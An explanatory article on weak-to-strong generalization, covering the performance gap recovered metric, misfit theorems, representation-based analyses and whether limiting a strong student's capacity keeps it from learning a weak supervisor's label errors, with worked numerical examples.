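# Limiting a strong student's capacity so that it does not learn its weak supervisor's errors

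## What problem is a limited student meant to solve?

In weak-to-strong generalization, a capable machine-learning model (the strong student) learns a task from the answers of a less capable one (the weak supervisor) and ends up more accurate than the supervisor. Some of these answers, called weak labels, are wrong, and the student tends to learn some of the supervisor's mistakes along with the task. One proposed remedy is to limit the student, for example by training only a small part of it or penalizing large changes to it, so that the mistakes are hard to reproduce.

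The idea comes from AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers steer language models largely by having people compare answers and training the models to give the kind they prefer. This works as long as people can tell which answer is better. But nobody can reliably check a million lines of intricate code by reading it, so a model trained on people's judgements of such code learns from labels that contain errors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to study this situation in advance, with a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the future system.

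### Three models and one ratio

Their experiment uses a supervisor, a student and a strong ceiling. The supervisor is a small pretrained model (one that has already learned from a large body of general data) that they fine-tune, or train further, on correct labels for a single task. It then labels a new set of examples. The student is a larger pretrained model that they fine-tune only on those weak labels. The strong ceiling is another copy of the larger model, fine-tuned on correct labels. Its accuracy represents what the larger model can do when trained without label errors.

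Burns and colleagues at OpenAI ran this experiment with models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They used 22 language-classification datasets, chess puzzles, and reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. They hoped a student could outperform its supervisor because a model that can write complicated code probably already represents whether the code does what the user asked, so the weak labels would have to elicit that knowledge rather than supply it.

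To score the result they defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

All three terms are accuracies measured against correct labels. A PGR of 1 means the student did as well as it would have if trained on correct labels, and a PGR of 0 means it did no better than its supervisor.

In one of their side experiments, on photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. The student, a simple classifier on top of a stronger vision model, reached 60.7%. Its ceiling was 63.7%, the accuracy the same classifier reached when it learned from correct labels. The student gained 4.1 points out of a possible 7.1, a PGR of about 58%. With a better vision model underneath, the student rose to 64.2%, but the ceiling rose to 74.9% and PGR fell to 41.5%. A more accurate student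 can therefore have a lower PGR, so the choice of ceiling matters a good deal.

The ratio can also take extreme values when the ceiling's accuracy is barely above the supervisor's, because the denominator is then close to zero. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports PGRs as extreme as 1537.5% and −1315.4% from running the three-model experiment on reward models from two open model families. A PGR is safest to read alongside the accuracies used to calculate it.

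On the language datasets, a GPT-4 student with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered around half of the gap. In chess, PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. In reward modelling, Burns and colleagues usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This is a concern because reward modelling is the task closest to how developers steer chatbots.

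Researchers were still using PGR to measure progress in 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat-preference task and reached a PGR of at most 0.23. A team of AI agents then reached 0.97 on the same task in five days. However, when the researchers applied another of the agents' methods to a production-scale model, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise.

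### Why a perfect imitator scores zero

If the student copied its supervisor exactly, its accuracy would equal the supervisor's and the numerator of PGR would be zero, however much the student had known beforehand. Burns and colleagues deliberately created something close to this case. They added a sentence to every question giving the supervisor's answer, so the student could copy the weak label from the question. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002.

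Real students fall somewhere between copying and independence. Student-supervisor agreement, the share of test inputs on which the two give the same answer, measures where. On a task with two possible answers, let $a$ be the supervisor's accuracy, $p$ the agreement on inputs where the supervisor is right, and $q$ the agreement on inputs where it is wrong. Then

$$\text{student accuracy} = ap + (1-a)(1-q), \qquad \text{agreement} = ap + (1-a)q.$$

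If a supervisor is 70% accurate and its student matches 95% of its correct answers and 60% of its mistakes, the student is 78.5% accurate and the two agree on 84.5% of answers. A student can therefore be much more accurate than its supervisor and still copy most of its mistakes. A student that copied none of them could agree with the supervisor on at most 70% of answers, so agreement above the supervisor's accuracy proves that the student copied some mistakes. Burns and colleagues often found agreement above that level on all three kinds of task.

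They also found that larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to reproduce them. This finding is in tension with the case for limiting students. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of other, smaller pretrained models from limited data. They doubt that future models will have the same trouble, because a model that has read an enormous amount of human writing may be very good at predicting what a human would say, including the mistakes.

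Changing the training loss can reduce copying. Burns and colleagues added a term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own answers, even where they contradict the weak label. This confidence loss lowered the student's agreement with its supervisor, mostly by reducing the share of mistakes it copied. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it also raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%.

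*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports newer figures for open models, also with the confidence loss. Averaged over 15 tasks and 12 pairings, the supervisor scored 79.2%, the student 82.5% and the ceiling 86.3%, which gives a PGR of about 46%. On inputs where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model right, the student was right 71.9% of the time. The gains were smaller on tasks where the supervisor and student had initially made similar errors.

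### Why more weak labels do not help

Training on more weak labels makes a student copy its supervisor's errors more closely, whereas in most of machine learning more data helps correct a model's errors. The difference comes from the training objective. The weak labels on the language datasets are probabilities. If the supervisor gives probability $w$ to "yes" and the student gives $s$, the standard loss on that input is $-w\log s-(1-w)\log(1-s)$, which is smallest when $s=w$, so exact imitation minimizes the loss. Many rules fit a small set of weak labels, and the student's pretraining can favor a good one. Each additional label narrows the choice toward the supervisor's rule, because the labels contain no independent evidence about where that rule is wrong. Burns and colleagues expect unlimited data to lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

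Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, observed students approaching that limit. They trained language models on other models' next-word predictions and varied the amount of text from 8 billion to 512 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A student larger than its teacher could outperform it, but only over a finite range of data. Past that range, the student's loss on real text rose again until it matched the teacher's. Their explanation is that a larger student can represent the teacher's function and eventually learns it from enough examples of the teacher's output.

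*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) analyzes linear regression, in which supervisor and student fit straight-line relationships of the same form. The student outperforms its supervisor only for an intermediate number of weak labels. With fewer, it gets too little signal, and with more, it inherits the supervisor's noise.

Imitating a supervisor's errors is different from overfitting in the textbook sense, where a model memorises its training examples and does poorly on new ones. More examples fix that problem. A student that imitates its supervisor has learned a general rule that reproduces the supervisor's errors on new inputs. The research group EleutherAI, which repeated the experiment with an open model of 0.5 billion parameters supervising one of 8 billion, makes the same distinction, noting that PGR is measured on a separate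 test set, so memorised examples cannot account for a low score.

The difference is clearest in the reward-modelling runs of Burns and colleagues. Those students trained for one epoch, so they saw each example only once. When supervisor and student were close in size, accuracy on correct labels typically rose throughout. When the student was much larger, accuracy often rose at first, then started to fall well before the epoch was over because the student was learning the supervisor's errors.

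Stopping each training run at its best point would have added about 5 percentage points of PGR in reward modelling, and about 15 on the language datasets compared with the end of training. Finding that point took correct labels, which a real weak supervisor could not provide. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) describes a similar pattern in a theoretical model, where a small neural network with plentiful data first corrects wrong labels and can then lose part of that gain with further training. Burns and colleagues took their own curves as a hint that better stopping rules or stronger regularisation (any method that keeps a model from fitting its data too closely) might recover a good part of what the students lost.

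### Hard limits and soft penalties

The explanation that Busbridge and colleagues give rests on the student's hypothesis class, the set of functions that training is able to reach. A large student ends up as a copy because the supervisor's function lies inside that set. If it lay outside, no quantity of weak labels could lead the student all the way to it. Training picks a function $f$ from a hypothesis class $H$ so as to minimise

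$$\text{average loss on the weak labels} + \lambda\,\Omega(f),$$

where $\Omega(f)$ is a cost on certain functions and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts. There are accordingly two places to intervene. A hard limit makes $H$ smaller. A soft penalty leaves $H$ alone and raises the cost of parts of it.

Four restrictions come up throughout the literature:

- A linear head keeps the student's internal features frozen and trains only a linear classifier on top of them.
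- A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains an addition $BA$ to it, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose product has rank at most $r$.
- Weight decay adds a cost proportional to the squared size of the weights.
- Dropout switches off a random share of the model's internal signals at each training step, so that no prediction can depend heavily on any one of them.

The linear head and the low-rank adapter are hard limits. Weight decay is a soft penalty, and dropout acts much like one, though it works by adding noise rather than an explicit penalty. Early stopping is also a soft limit, since it excludes functions that take long to reach in training. The method of Le and colleagues is soft too, and penalises drift from the internal representations the student had after pretraining.

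Hard limits and soft penalties differ in practice when the evidence for an error is strong. Under a hard limit, the student cannot learn an error it cannot express, however often the weak labels repeat it. A soft penalty still lets the student learn an error if it is regular enough to outweigh the penalty. In EleutherAI's Bayesian account of the soft case, the weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rule than for the truth, so the student will favour the truth only if it starts with a strong enough prior for it. A penalty is one way to strengthen a prior. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves that in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on squared weights, the student's penalty can compensate for too small a penalty on the supervisor.

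The trouble is that no restriction can tell an error from a right answer. A linear head excludes every function that is not linear in the frozen features, and the correct function may be among them. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give the trade-off an exact form for squared error and a student that can fit only linear combinations of fixed features:

$$\text{supervisor's error} - \text{student's error} = F - A.$$

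Here $F$ is the part of the supervisor's error that the student cannot represent and so filters out, and $A$ is the error that the restricted student would have even with correct labels. Removing features from the student can raise $F$ and $A$ but cannot lower either. The student has a lower error than its supervisor when $F$ is larger than $A$, and the supervisor's accuracy alone does not determine whether it is. In one construction, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two worlds. The student's error is 3 in the world where it cannot represent the large errors and 6 in the other.

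It is therefore hard to predict whether a limited student will help. Burns and colleagues tried low-rank adapters, stronger weight decay and dropout on their language models and found no significant improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. The restrictions may have blocked very few of the supervisor's errors, or they may have blocked many but also stopped the student from learning as much that was correct.

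## Why can a student that cannot express an error beat its supervisor?

Suppose the correct grade for an essay depends on the quality of its argument with weight 1, on its clarity with weight 0.4, and on its length not at all. A weak supervisor grades with weights 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5, so it slightly undervalues argument and clarity, and it rewards long essays. If the three qualities vary independently and on the same scale (mean 0, variance 1), each grader is a point in a space with three axes. The average squared difference between two graders is then the squared distance between their points. The truth is (1, 0.4, 0), the weak label is (0.8, 0.3, 0.5), and the supervisor's error is

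$$0.2^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.30.$$

Given enough weak labels, a student that can use all three axes ends up at the supervisor's point, so its error is also 0.30. A student whose features carry no information about length is confined to the plane of the first two axes. Training takes it to the point in that plane closest to the supervisor's point, (0.8, 0.3, 0), where its error is 0.05. That is five sixths lower than the supervisor's error, even though the student never saw a correct grade. The remaining 0.05 comes from undervaluing argument and clarity, a mistake that the student can express and therefore copies.

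A student that can use only the first axis learns (0.8, 0, 0), with an error of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. It still beats the supervisor, but the tighter restriction also prevents it from using clarity, which should count toward the grade.

### The misfit theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a general version of this result. Let $V$ be the student's hypothesis class, $g$ the correct function, $w$ the supervisor's function and $s$ the student after training on $w$. Write $\|u\|^2$ for the average of $u(x)^2$ over inputs, and $\langle u,v\rangle$ for the average of $u(x)v(x)$. The theorem has three conditions:

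- $V$ is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members.
- $V$ contains the truth $g$.
- Training finds the member of $V$ closest to $w$ in squared distance.

Then

$$\|s-g\|^2 \;\le\; \|w-g\|^2 - \|s-w\|^2 .$$

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit, which is the disagreement between the trained student and the weak labels. The proof takes four steps.

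1. Start at the student and move a small fraction $t$ of the way towards the truth, to $s_t = s + t(g-s)$. This point lies in $V$, because $g$ is in $V$ and $V$ is convex. Both assumptions about the class enter here.
2. Since $s$ is the closest member of $V$ to $w$, the new point cannot be closer, so $\|s_t-w\|^2 \ge \|s-w\|^2$. Expanding the left side and cancelling gives $2t\langle g-s,\,s-w\rangle + t^2\|g-s\|^2 \ge 0$. This step needs training to have found the true minimum.
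3. Divide by $t$ and let $t$ shrink to zero. What remains is $\langle g-s,\,s-w\rangle \ge 0$. In the triangle formed by truth, student and supervisor, the angle at the student is at least a right angle.
4. Expand the supervisor's error around the student: $\|g-w\|^2 = \|g-s\|^2 + \|s-w\|^2 + 2\langle g-s,\,s-w\rangle$. The last term is not negative, so dropping it gives the theorem. Steps 2 and 4 use squared loss, since other losses do not expand in this way.

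If $V$ consists of all linear combinations of some fixed features, the student can also move directly away from the truth without leaving $V$. The inner product in step 3 is then exactly zero, and the inequality becomes an equality. The three essay graders are of this kind:

| Axes available | Trained student | Misfit | Supervisor's error minus misfit | Student's actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
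| First and second | (0.8, 0.3, 0) | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| All three | (0.8, 0.3, 0.5) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| First only | (0.8, 0, 0) | 0.34 | −0.04 | 0.20 |

In the last row, the formula gives an impossible negative error. The theorem does not apply there because the truth has a weight of 0.4 on an axis that the student lacks. The identity from Li and Cai still applies. The student filters out $0.1^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.26$ of the supervisor's error but adds $0.4^2 = 0.16$ by missing part of the truth, so the error falls by 0.10 overall.

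The last row also shows the danger of using misfit to measure how many mistakes the student has avoided learning, which people may do because they can compute it without correct labels. Of the two restricted students, the one-axis student has both the larger misfit and the larger error. Part of its misfit comes from correct information that it failed to learn.

The theorem requires the student's class to be convex as well as to contain the truth. Suppose the correct answer is always 0, the supervisor always answers 0.6, and the student can answer only "always 0" or "always 1". The student's class contains the truth, but training picks "always 1" because 1 is closer to 0.6. The student's squared error is then 1, while the supervisor's is 0.36. A linear head trained on squared loss has a convex class. A fully fine-tuned neural network generally does not, and neither does a low-rank adapter,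 since the average of two updates of rank $r$ can have rank $2r$. The theorem therefore covers only some of the restrictions that people have tried.

The result holds for any supervisor, which makes it general but weak. If the supervisor's function lies in $V$, the guaranteed gain is zero.

Charikar and colleagues also proved an approximate version for a class that nearly contains the truth and a student trained on finitely many weak labels. This adds terms to the bound that shrink as the class gets closer to the truth and as the number of labels grows. With more weak labels, the two-axis essay grader gets closer to (0.8, 0.3, 0).

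### From squared loss to classification

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss, and not on squared distance. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the theorem to Bregman divergences. For a convex function $\psi$, the divergence between $x$ and $y$ is

$$D(x,y) = \psi(x) - \psi(y) - \nabla\psi(y)\cdot(x-y),$$

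the gap at $x$ between $\psi$ and its tangent at $y$. Squared distance is one example. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which differs from cross-entropy only by a constant that no model can change. If $s$ is the member of a convex class that minimises $D(s,w)$, and $g$ is also in the class, then

$$D(g,s) \le D(g,w) - D(s,w).$$

This has the same form as before, with the misfit as the last term, but the order of the arguments now matters because $D(s,w)$ and $D(w,s)$ differ. Standard training puts the weak label first and minimises $\text{KL}(w\|s)$, while the theorem requires $\text{KL}(s\|w)$, so the guarantee does not cover a student trained in the usual way. The reversed loss penalises a student much more for being unsure where its supervisor is sure. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.001 and the student gives it 0.5, the standard divergence is 0.69 and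 the reversed one is 2.76.

The theorem also needs the student's class to be convex, and the class of linear classifiers is not. A linear classifier turns a weighted sum of features into a probability with an S-shaped curve, and the average of a steep curve and a shallow one is not another curve of the same family. Mulgund and Pabbaraju instead train a weighted average of $k$ linear heads, which adds an error term of order $1/\sqrt{k}$ in binary classification. Their method also requires the heads to avoid probabilities too close to 0 or 1, which a penalty on the weights can enforce. Surprisingly, averaging the heads makes the student's class larger, but this helps because the theorem depends on convexity, which a smaller class can lack.

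The guarantee concerns loss, so a student can achieve a lower loss than its supervisor without getting more answers right. The theorem also implies that the gain should be at least as large as the misfit, up to the error term, but when Mulgund and Pabbaraju trained such heads on real text and image datasets, the misfit was consistently larger. They traced much of the discrepancy to the assumption that the class contains the truth, since even heads trained on correct labels had a substantial test loss. When they scored supervisor and student against the predictions of the best such head instead of the correct labels, misfit and gain were much closer. The misfit is therefore likely to overstate the gain on real tasks.

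### Which directions carry errors into the student

The misfit theorem takes the supervisor's errors as given. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) traces them to what each model's internal features can express. The paper treats training as fitting a linear function on fixed features. It separates the features into a principal part, whose statistics in the training sample match those of the whole population, and a remainder that behaves like noise. Only what a model learns through the principal part carries over to new inputs.

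For each model they define a matrix that acts as a soft projection on patterns of answers over the $n$ training inputs. If $K$ is the matrix of inner products between the inputs' principal features and $c$ is the total amount of regularisation, the matrix is

$$P = \tfrac{1}{n}K\left(\tfrac{1}{n}K + cI\right)^{-1}.$$

It keeps a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+c)$ of a pattern whose strength in the features (its eigenvalue in $K/n$) is $\lambda$. Strong patterns pass almost unchanged and weak ones nearly vanish. Let $P_w$ be the supervisor's matrix, $P_s$ the student's, and $y$ the list of correct labels. The main result is that the average squared difference between the student and its strong ceiling is approximately

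$$\tfrac{1}{n}\,\|P_s(I-P_w)\,y\|^2 .$$

The term $(I-P_w)y$ is the part of the correct answers that the supervisor cannot produce, which is the supervisor's error up to sign. Multiplying by $P_s$ keeps the part of that error that the student can express. An error harms the student if it lies in a direction that the student represents well and the supervisor represents badly. The supervisor makes few mistakes in directions that both models represent well, and mistakes in directions that the student represents badly do not affect its predictions on new inputs.

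A simple example shows how a weak label like the essay supervisor's might arise. Let the correct answer $y$ be a random number with variance 1. The student has a feature equal to $y$, while the supervisor has only $\sqrt{0.6}\,y + \sqrt{0.4}\,\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is irrelevant noise with the same variance. The supervisor cannot separate $y$ from $\zeta$, so its best prediction, about $0.6y + 0.49\zeta$, understates $y$ and includes some of the noise. On axes for $y$ and $\zeta$, the truth is (1, 0) and the weak label is (0.6, 0.49). The supervisor's average squared error is therefore $0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40$. A student trained on these labels inherits the 0.16, which lies along $y$, but not the 0.24, because it cannot express $\zeta$.

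The student in this case also has a very large number of pure-noise features, which reduce its misfit to the weak labels to nearly zero on the training inputs. On new inputs, its error is still 0.16 and its misfit is 0.24, which exactly equals its gain over the supervisor. In the theorem of Charikar and colleagues, misfit is an average over the whole population of inputs, so a low training loss does not by itself mean that the student has become a copy of its supervisor.

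Xue and colleagues tested this account by measuring the size of the matrix $P_s(I-P_w)$, which can be computed without correct labels. The size correlated strongly with the student's error across 150 small transformers that supervised a molecular model, and across experiments with 52 language models. In one of these experiments, 28 smaller models supervised Qwen-7B, all of whose weights were trainable. The correlation is good evidence that the overlap matters outside linear theory, but less direct evidence for limiting a student, because each experiment held the student fixed and changed the supervisor. The measure also has four adjustable settings, and the choice of settings could have made the correlation look stronger.

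The formula is also limited as a guide to choosing a restriction, because it measures the distance to the strong ceiling of the same restricted student. If $P_s$ were zero, the student would learn nothing from either kind of label, so the distance would also be zero. Shrinking $P_s$ is therefore worthwhile only while it still covers the truth.

### Errors that come from a noisy sample

A supervisor with adequate features can also be wrong because it learned from a small or noisy set of ground-truth labels. The grader might overrate long essays because a few long ones in its training set happened to get generous marks. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, analyse this kind of error, called variance. They use a model's intrinsic dimension for a task, which is the number of independent directions in which its relevant features vary.

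Let the supervisor have intrinsic dimension $d_w$ and learn from $n$ correct labels with noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The student has intrinsic dimension $d_s$ and learns from $N$ weak labels. Let $d_{\text{both}}$ measure the overlap between the two sets of directions, from 0 if they are perpendicular up to the smaller of the two dimensions. For Gaussian features and linear regression without a penalty, the variances are

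$$\text{supervisor: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n-d_w-1}\,d_w, \qquad \text{student: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n-d_w-1}\left(d_{\text{both}} + \frac{d_s}{N}\,(d_w-d_{\text{both}})\right).$$

In the shared directions, the student has all of the supervisor's variance, and more weak labels do not reduce it. In the supervisor's other directions, the variance is multiplied by $d_s/N$, where $N$ is the number of weak labels. With $d_w = 200$, $d_s = 100$ and $N = 2{,}000$, the student has about 10% of the supervisor's variance if the overlap is 10, and about 48% if it is 90.

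Dong and colleagues explain the effect with the example of recognising a car's make. The supervisor uses the car's overall design, which is complicated, and the student uses the logo, which is simple. Mistakes that the supervisor makes because of chance patterns in designs are almost unrelated to logos, so they affect the student like random label noise, which averages out over many examples.

This gives a second reason to restrict a student. Removing directions from its feature space lowers its variance in the formula, as long as the remaining features can still express the task. It also makes additional weak labels useful in a new way, because they average away whatever lies outside the overlap. The account does not cover errors that the supervisor would make even with unlimited correct labels. In simulations with so little label noise that variance no longer dominated, the student could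 fail to beat its supervisor. With an overlap of 90, it did beat the supervisor but did worse than the same strong model trained directly on the supervisor's few correct labels.

A student that can in principle express its teacher's errors can still beat the teacher if it learns little of them. In the regression analysis of *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), the student matches its teacher in the leading directions, where both learn well, and differs in the weak ones. In the weak directions, the noise contributes to the teacher's error with a coefficient of $\tfrac12$ and to the student's with $2\delta^2$, where $\delta$ measures how far the student has learned those directions. Early stopping keeps $\delta$ near zero. If other errors are small, the student has a lower error than the teacher whenever $\delta$ is below $\tfrac12$.

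### Students that fit every weak label and still win

Several analyses show that a student can beat its supervisor even when it can fit all the weak labels, so a student doesn't have to be unable to express an error to avoid it. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) studies a particularly demanding case, in which the supervisor does barely better than guessing, the student's features can reproduce the supervisor completely, and training continues until the student matches every weak label. With enough weak labels, the student's accuracy still approaches 100%.

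The student in this model has more features than training examples, so many different weightings fit the labels. Training picks the one with the smallest squared weights, as gradient descent from zero does. A feature that varies a lot needs only a small weight to have a large effect, so this rule favours high-variance directions. Wu and Sahai assume that the correct answer lies along one of these. The rest of the weak label spreads thinly over a great many low-variance directions. If $r$ is the ratio of surviving signal to contamination in the trained student, its accuracy is

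$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi\arctan r,$$

which is 75% for $r=1$ and about 97% for $r=10$. Their proof also needs an upper limit on the number of weak labels. They expect plain imitation once the labels far outnumber the features.

Oh et al. show how this depends on the amount of data, using a small network whose features change during training. Their artificial images contain easy signals, hard signals and random noise: 40% have only easy signals, 30% only hard ones and 30% both. The supervisor is a linear network that cannot learn the hard signals, so it guesses on the hard-only images and reaches an accuracy of 0.851. The student can learn both kinds. It can learn what the hard signals mean from the images that contain both, because the supervisor labels those correctly using the easy signals.

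With 75 weak labels, the student fitted all of them and did about as well as its supervisor on new images, having mostly memorised the noise in each training image. With 2,000, it also overfitted the weak labels but was more accurate than the supervisor. It had seen enough images to learn the hard signals, and it could fit the wrong labels by memorising noise that never recurs.

The largest run, with 20,000, showed the pattern already mentioned of early correction followed by decline. The student's accuracy on new images was nearly perfect while it still contradicted the supervisor's wrong labels, but fell as it fitted more of them. Oh and colleagues suggest that the wrongly labelled hard images, which now had the largest losses, came to dominate the updates and made the student unlearn the hard signals, though they did not prove this last part. In the smaller run, the ability to fit wrong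 labels was harmless because the student fitted them with noise.

They found a similar rise and fall on altered pictures of handwritten digits, some of them dimmed to act as hard signals. The accuracies are averages over five runs:

| Weak labels | Supervisor (%) | Student (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.06 | 84.62 | −1.44 |
| 1,000 | 85.93 | 88.34 | +2.41 |
| 1,500 | 86.42 | 88.46 | +2.04 |
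| 2,000 | 86.69 | 87.44 | +0.75 |
| 2,500 | 85.86 | 86.55 | +0.69 |

The standard deviation of the student's results across runs was one to four points, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single row.

These students have no explicit restriction, but something still keeps them from becoming copies. The ridgeless regression analysis by Zeinalpour and Najafi identifies it exactly in a simple case. Supervisor and student have the same $p$ features, the same training rule and no penalty on the weights. The student trains on $m$ weak labels until it fits them all. If $m$ is at least $p$, its weights equal the supervisor's. If $m$ is smaller, the labels leave some weights undetermined and the smallest-weights rule settles them, so that

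$$\beta_{\text{student}} = P\,\beta_{\text{supervisor}},$$

where $P$ projects onto the $m$-dimensional space spanned by the student's training inputs. This is the same operation that removed the length axis from the essay grader. Here a shortage of data performs it, and the directions depend on which inputs the student happened to see.

Such a projection removes signal as well as error. It helps only because it tends to keep high-variance directions, where the supervisor's weights contain relatively more signal. When every direction has the same variance, signal and error shrink alike, and the student gains nothing. In simulations with 400 features and a moderate fall-off in variance, where the supervisor was trained on 200 noisy examples, the student overtook its supervisor at about 17 weak labels. Its advantage then faded towards zero as the number of weak labels approached 400. With a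 steeper fall-off and more noise, the student beat its supervisor with one or two weak labels and again with about 29 or more, but not in between.

Zeinalpour and Najafi also vary the student's width directly, in a second model where each network sees the input through its own random features. In one setting with 400 input dimensions, a supervisor with 64 features and 900 weak labels, the theory predicts that the student beats its supervisor if it has between about 101 and 400 features. A narrower student loses too much of the signal, and a wider one reproduces the supervisor exactly, including its errors. Limiting the student's capacity therefore helps in this setting, though the winning student is still wider than its supervisor.

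The result depends on weak labels being plentiful. When there are fewer weak labels than the student has features, the shortage of labels already limits how much of the supervisor's error the student learns, and extra width only reduces estimation noise. Making the student somewhat narrower then removes no more of that error and can make the student's predictions worse. Large language models have far more trainable weights than most fine-tuning sets have examples, which may partly explain why Burns and colleagues saw no gain from adding restrictions.

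## Which supervisor errors does a restriction remove?

Restrictions block patterns that are complicated for the student, so they may not block a supervisor's mistakes when those mistakes are simple. Suppose a supervisor labels 13,000 prompts and gets 20% of them wrong. If the mistakes fall at random, a student can reproduce them only by storing which 2,600 labels are wrong, which takes about 9,400 bits. If the supervisor is instead wrong on the longest 20% of prompts, a student that already represents length needs to store only the cut-off length, which takes about 14 bits. This is a systematic error, meaning one that can be predicted from the input.

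More data widens the difference. Storing random mistakes that occur at rate $e$ among $n$ labels takes about $nH(e)$ bits, where

$$H(e) = -e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e).$$

Memorising random mistakes at a 20% error rate takes 0.72 bits per label, so the total grows as fast as the data, and the stored mistakes don't help to predict the next one. The length rule takes hardly more bits for a million labels than for a thousand, and it predicts every new mistake. Training doesn't literally count bits, but a limit on capacity has a similar effect. It makes thousands of exceptions harder to memorise and barely affects the learning of a one-number rule.

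The correct answers may also follow a more complicated pattern than the supervisor's errors. For example, deciding whether one sentence implies or contradicts another requires understanding both. A supervisor that answers "contradicts" whenever the second sentence contains a word like "not" or "never" uses a far simpler rule. A tight restriction could stop the student from learning the task but still let it learn the rule.

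Li and Cai give an example in which the same restriction helps or harms depending on facts that the student's data do not contain. In it, $u$, $z$ and $v$ are independent coin flips worth +1 or −1. The weak label is $2u+z+v$, and the student can express $u$ and $z$ but not $v$, so it learns $2u+z$. If the truth is $\tfrac12u+v$, the supervisor was right to include $v$, and omitting it raises the squared error from 3.25 to 4.25. If the truth is $-\tfrac12u-v$, including $v$ was a mistake, and omitting it lowers the error from 11.25 to 8.25. The inputs, the weak labels and the trained student are identical in both cases, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish them.

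### Same accuracy, different mistakes

Burns and colleagues compared random and systematic errors using supervisors that their student could copy exactly. They took the internal features that a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family computes for a set of science questions. Each supervisor was a linear probe that used only the first $k$ features. It learned from 10,000 correct labels and then labelled 13,000 other questions. The student was a linear probe on all the features, so it could reproduce any of these supervisors by giving the remaining features zero weight.

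The students were only slightly more accurate than these weak supervisors. They also agreed with the supervisors' labels much more often than those labels were correct, so they had copied many mistakes. Burns and colleagues then took the correct labels and flipped some at random until the labels were only as accurate as the supervisors' labels. Students trained on the flipped set were far more accurate than the labels in it.

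Burns and colleagues also combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from the supervisor with 300 features. The student was about as accurate as this supervisor had been before the flips, so training averaged away the random errors and kept the systematic ones. All of these students were linear heads with a light penalty on their weights. These two common restrictions did little to stop the students from learning mistakes that their features could express.

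In a second experiment, Burns and colleagues created six sets of weak labels for each of several language datasets. All six had the same error rate, but the wrong labels fell in different places:

- wherever a real weak model made its mistakes
- on random examples
- on the longest prompts
- on the shortest prompts
- on the examples where the strong ceiling model was least confident
- on the examples where the strong ceiling model was most confidently correct

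The resulting PGRs varied widely. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training. When the labels came from a real weak model, students often improved at first and then learned the model's errors. When the errors were on the longest prompts, students learned them much faster.

The accuracy of a set of weak labels is therefore a poor predictor of what a student will learn from them. Burns and colleagues point out that random errors are also a poor substitute for human ones. A restriction that works well against randomly flipped labels may not help at all with a mistake that most people make for the same reason.

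### When copying a mistake costs correct answers

A student may be able to represent its supervisor's mistake and still avoid it, because learning it would make the student give wrong answers on other inputs. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) formalizes this idea as a condition called expansion. In its example, a crude supervisor labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label.

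The supervisor mislabels negative reviews that contain the word "incredible", but it may correctly label a paraphrase of one of these reviews that uses "horrible" instead. A student that gives both versions the same label can copy the supervisor's mistake only by also mislabelling the paraphrase, which the supervisor got right.

To make this precise, take all the labelled reviews with the same true answer. Call a review good if its weak label is correct and bad if it is wrong. The neighbours of a review are its paraphrases, or more generally any inputs that the student should treat alike. Let $U$ be a set of good reviews that some student in the hypothesis class gets right along with all their neighbours, and let $N(U)$ be the set of those neighbours. Expansion with strength $c$ means that, for every such $U$ above some minimum size,

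$$\text{share of bad reviews in } N(U) \;>\; c \times \text{share of good reviews in } U .$$

Suppose that $c$ is 0.8, that 20% of the weak labels are wrong, and that the student always gives neighbours the same answer. If the student gets every correctly labelled review right, it must also get at least 80% of the mislabelled ones right, so it copies at most one mistake in five. If it copies exactly that many, it disagrees with 16% of the weak labels. To copy half of the mistakes, it would have to get at least 37.5% of the correctly labelled reviews wrong, and it would then disagree with at least 40% of the weak labels. For such a student, fitting the weak labels well therefore means copying few of their mistakes.

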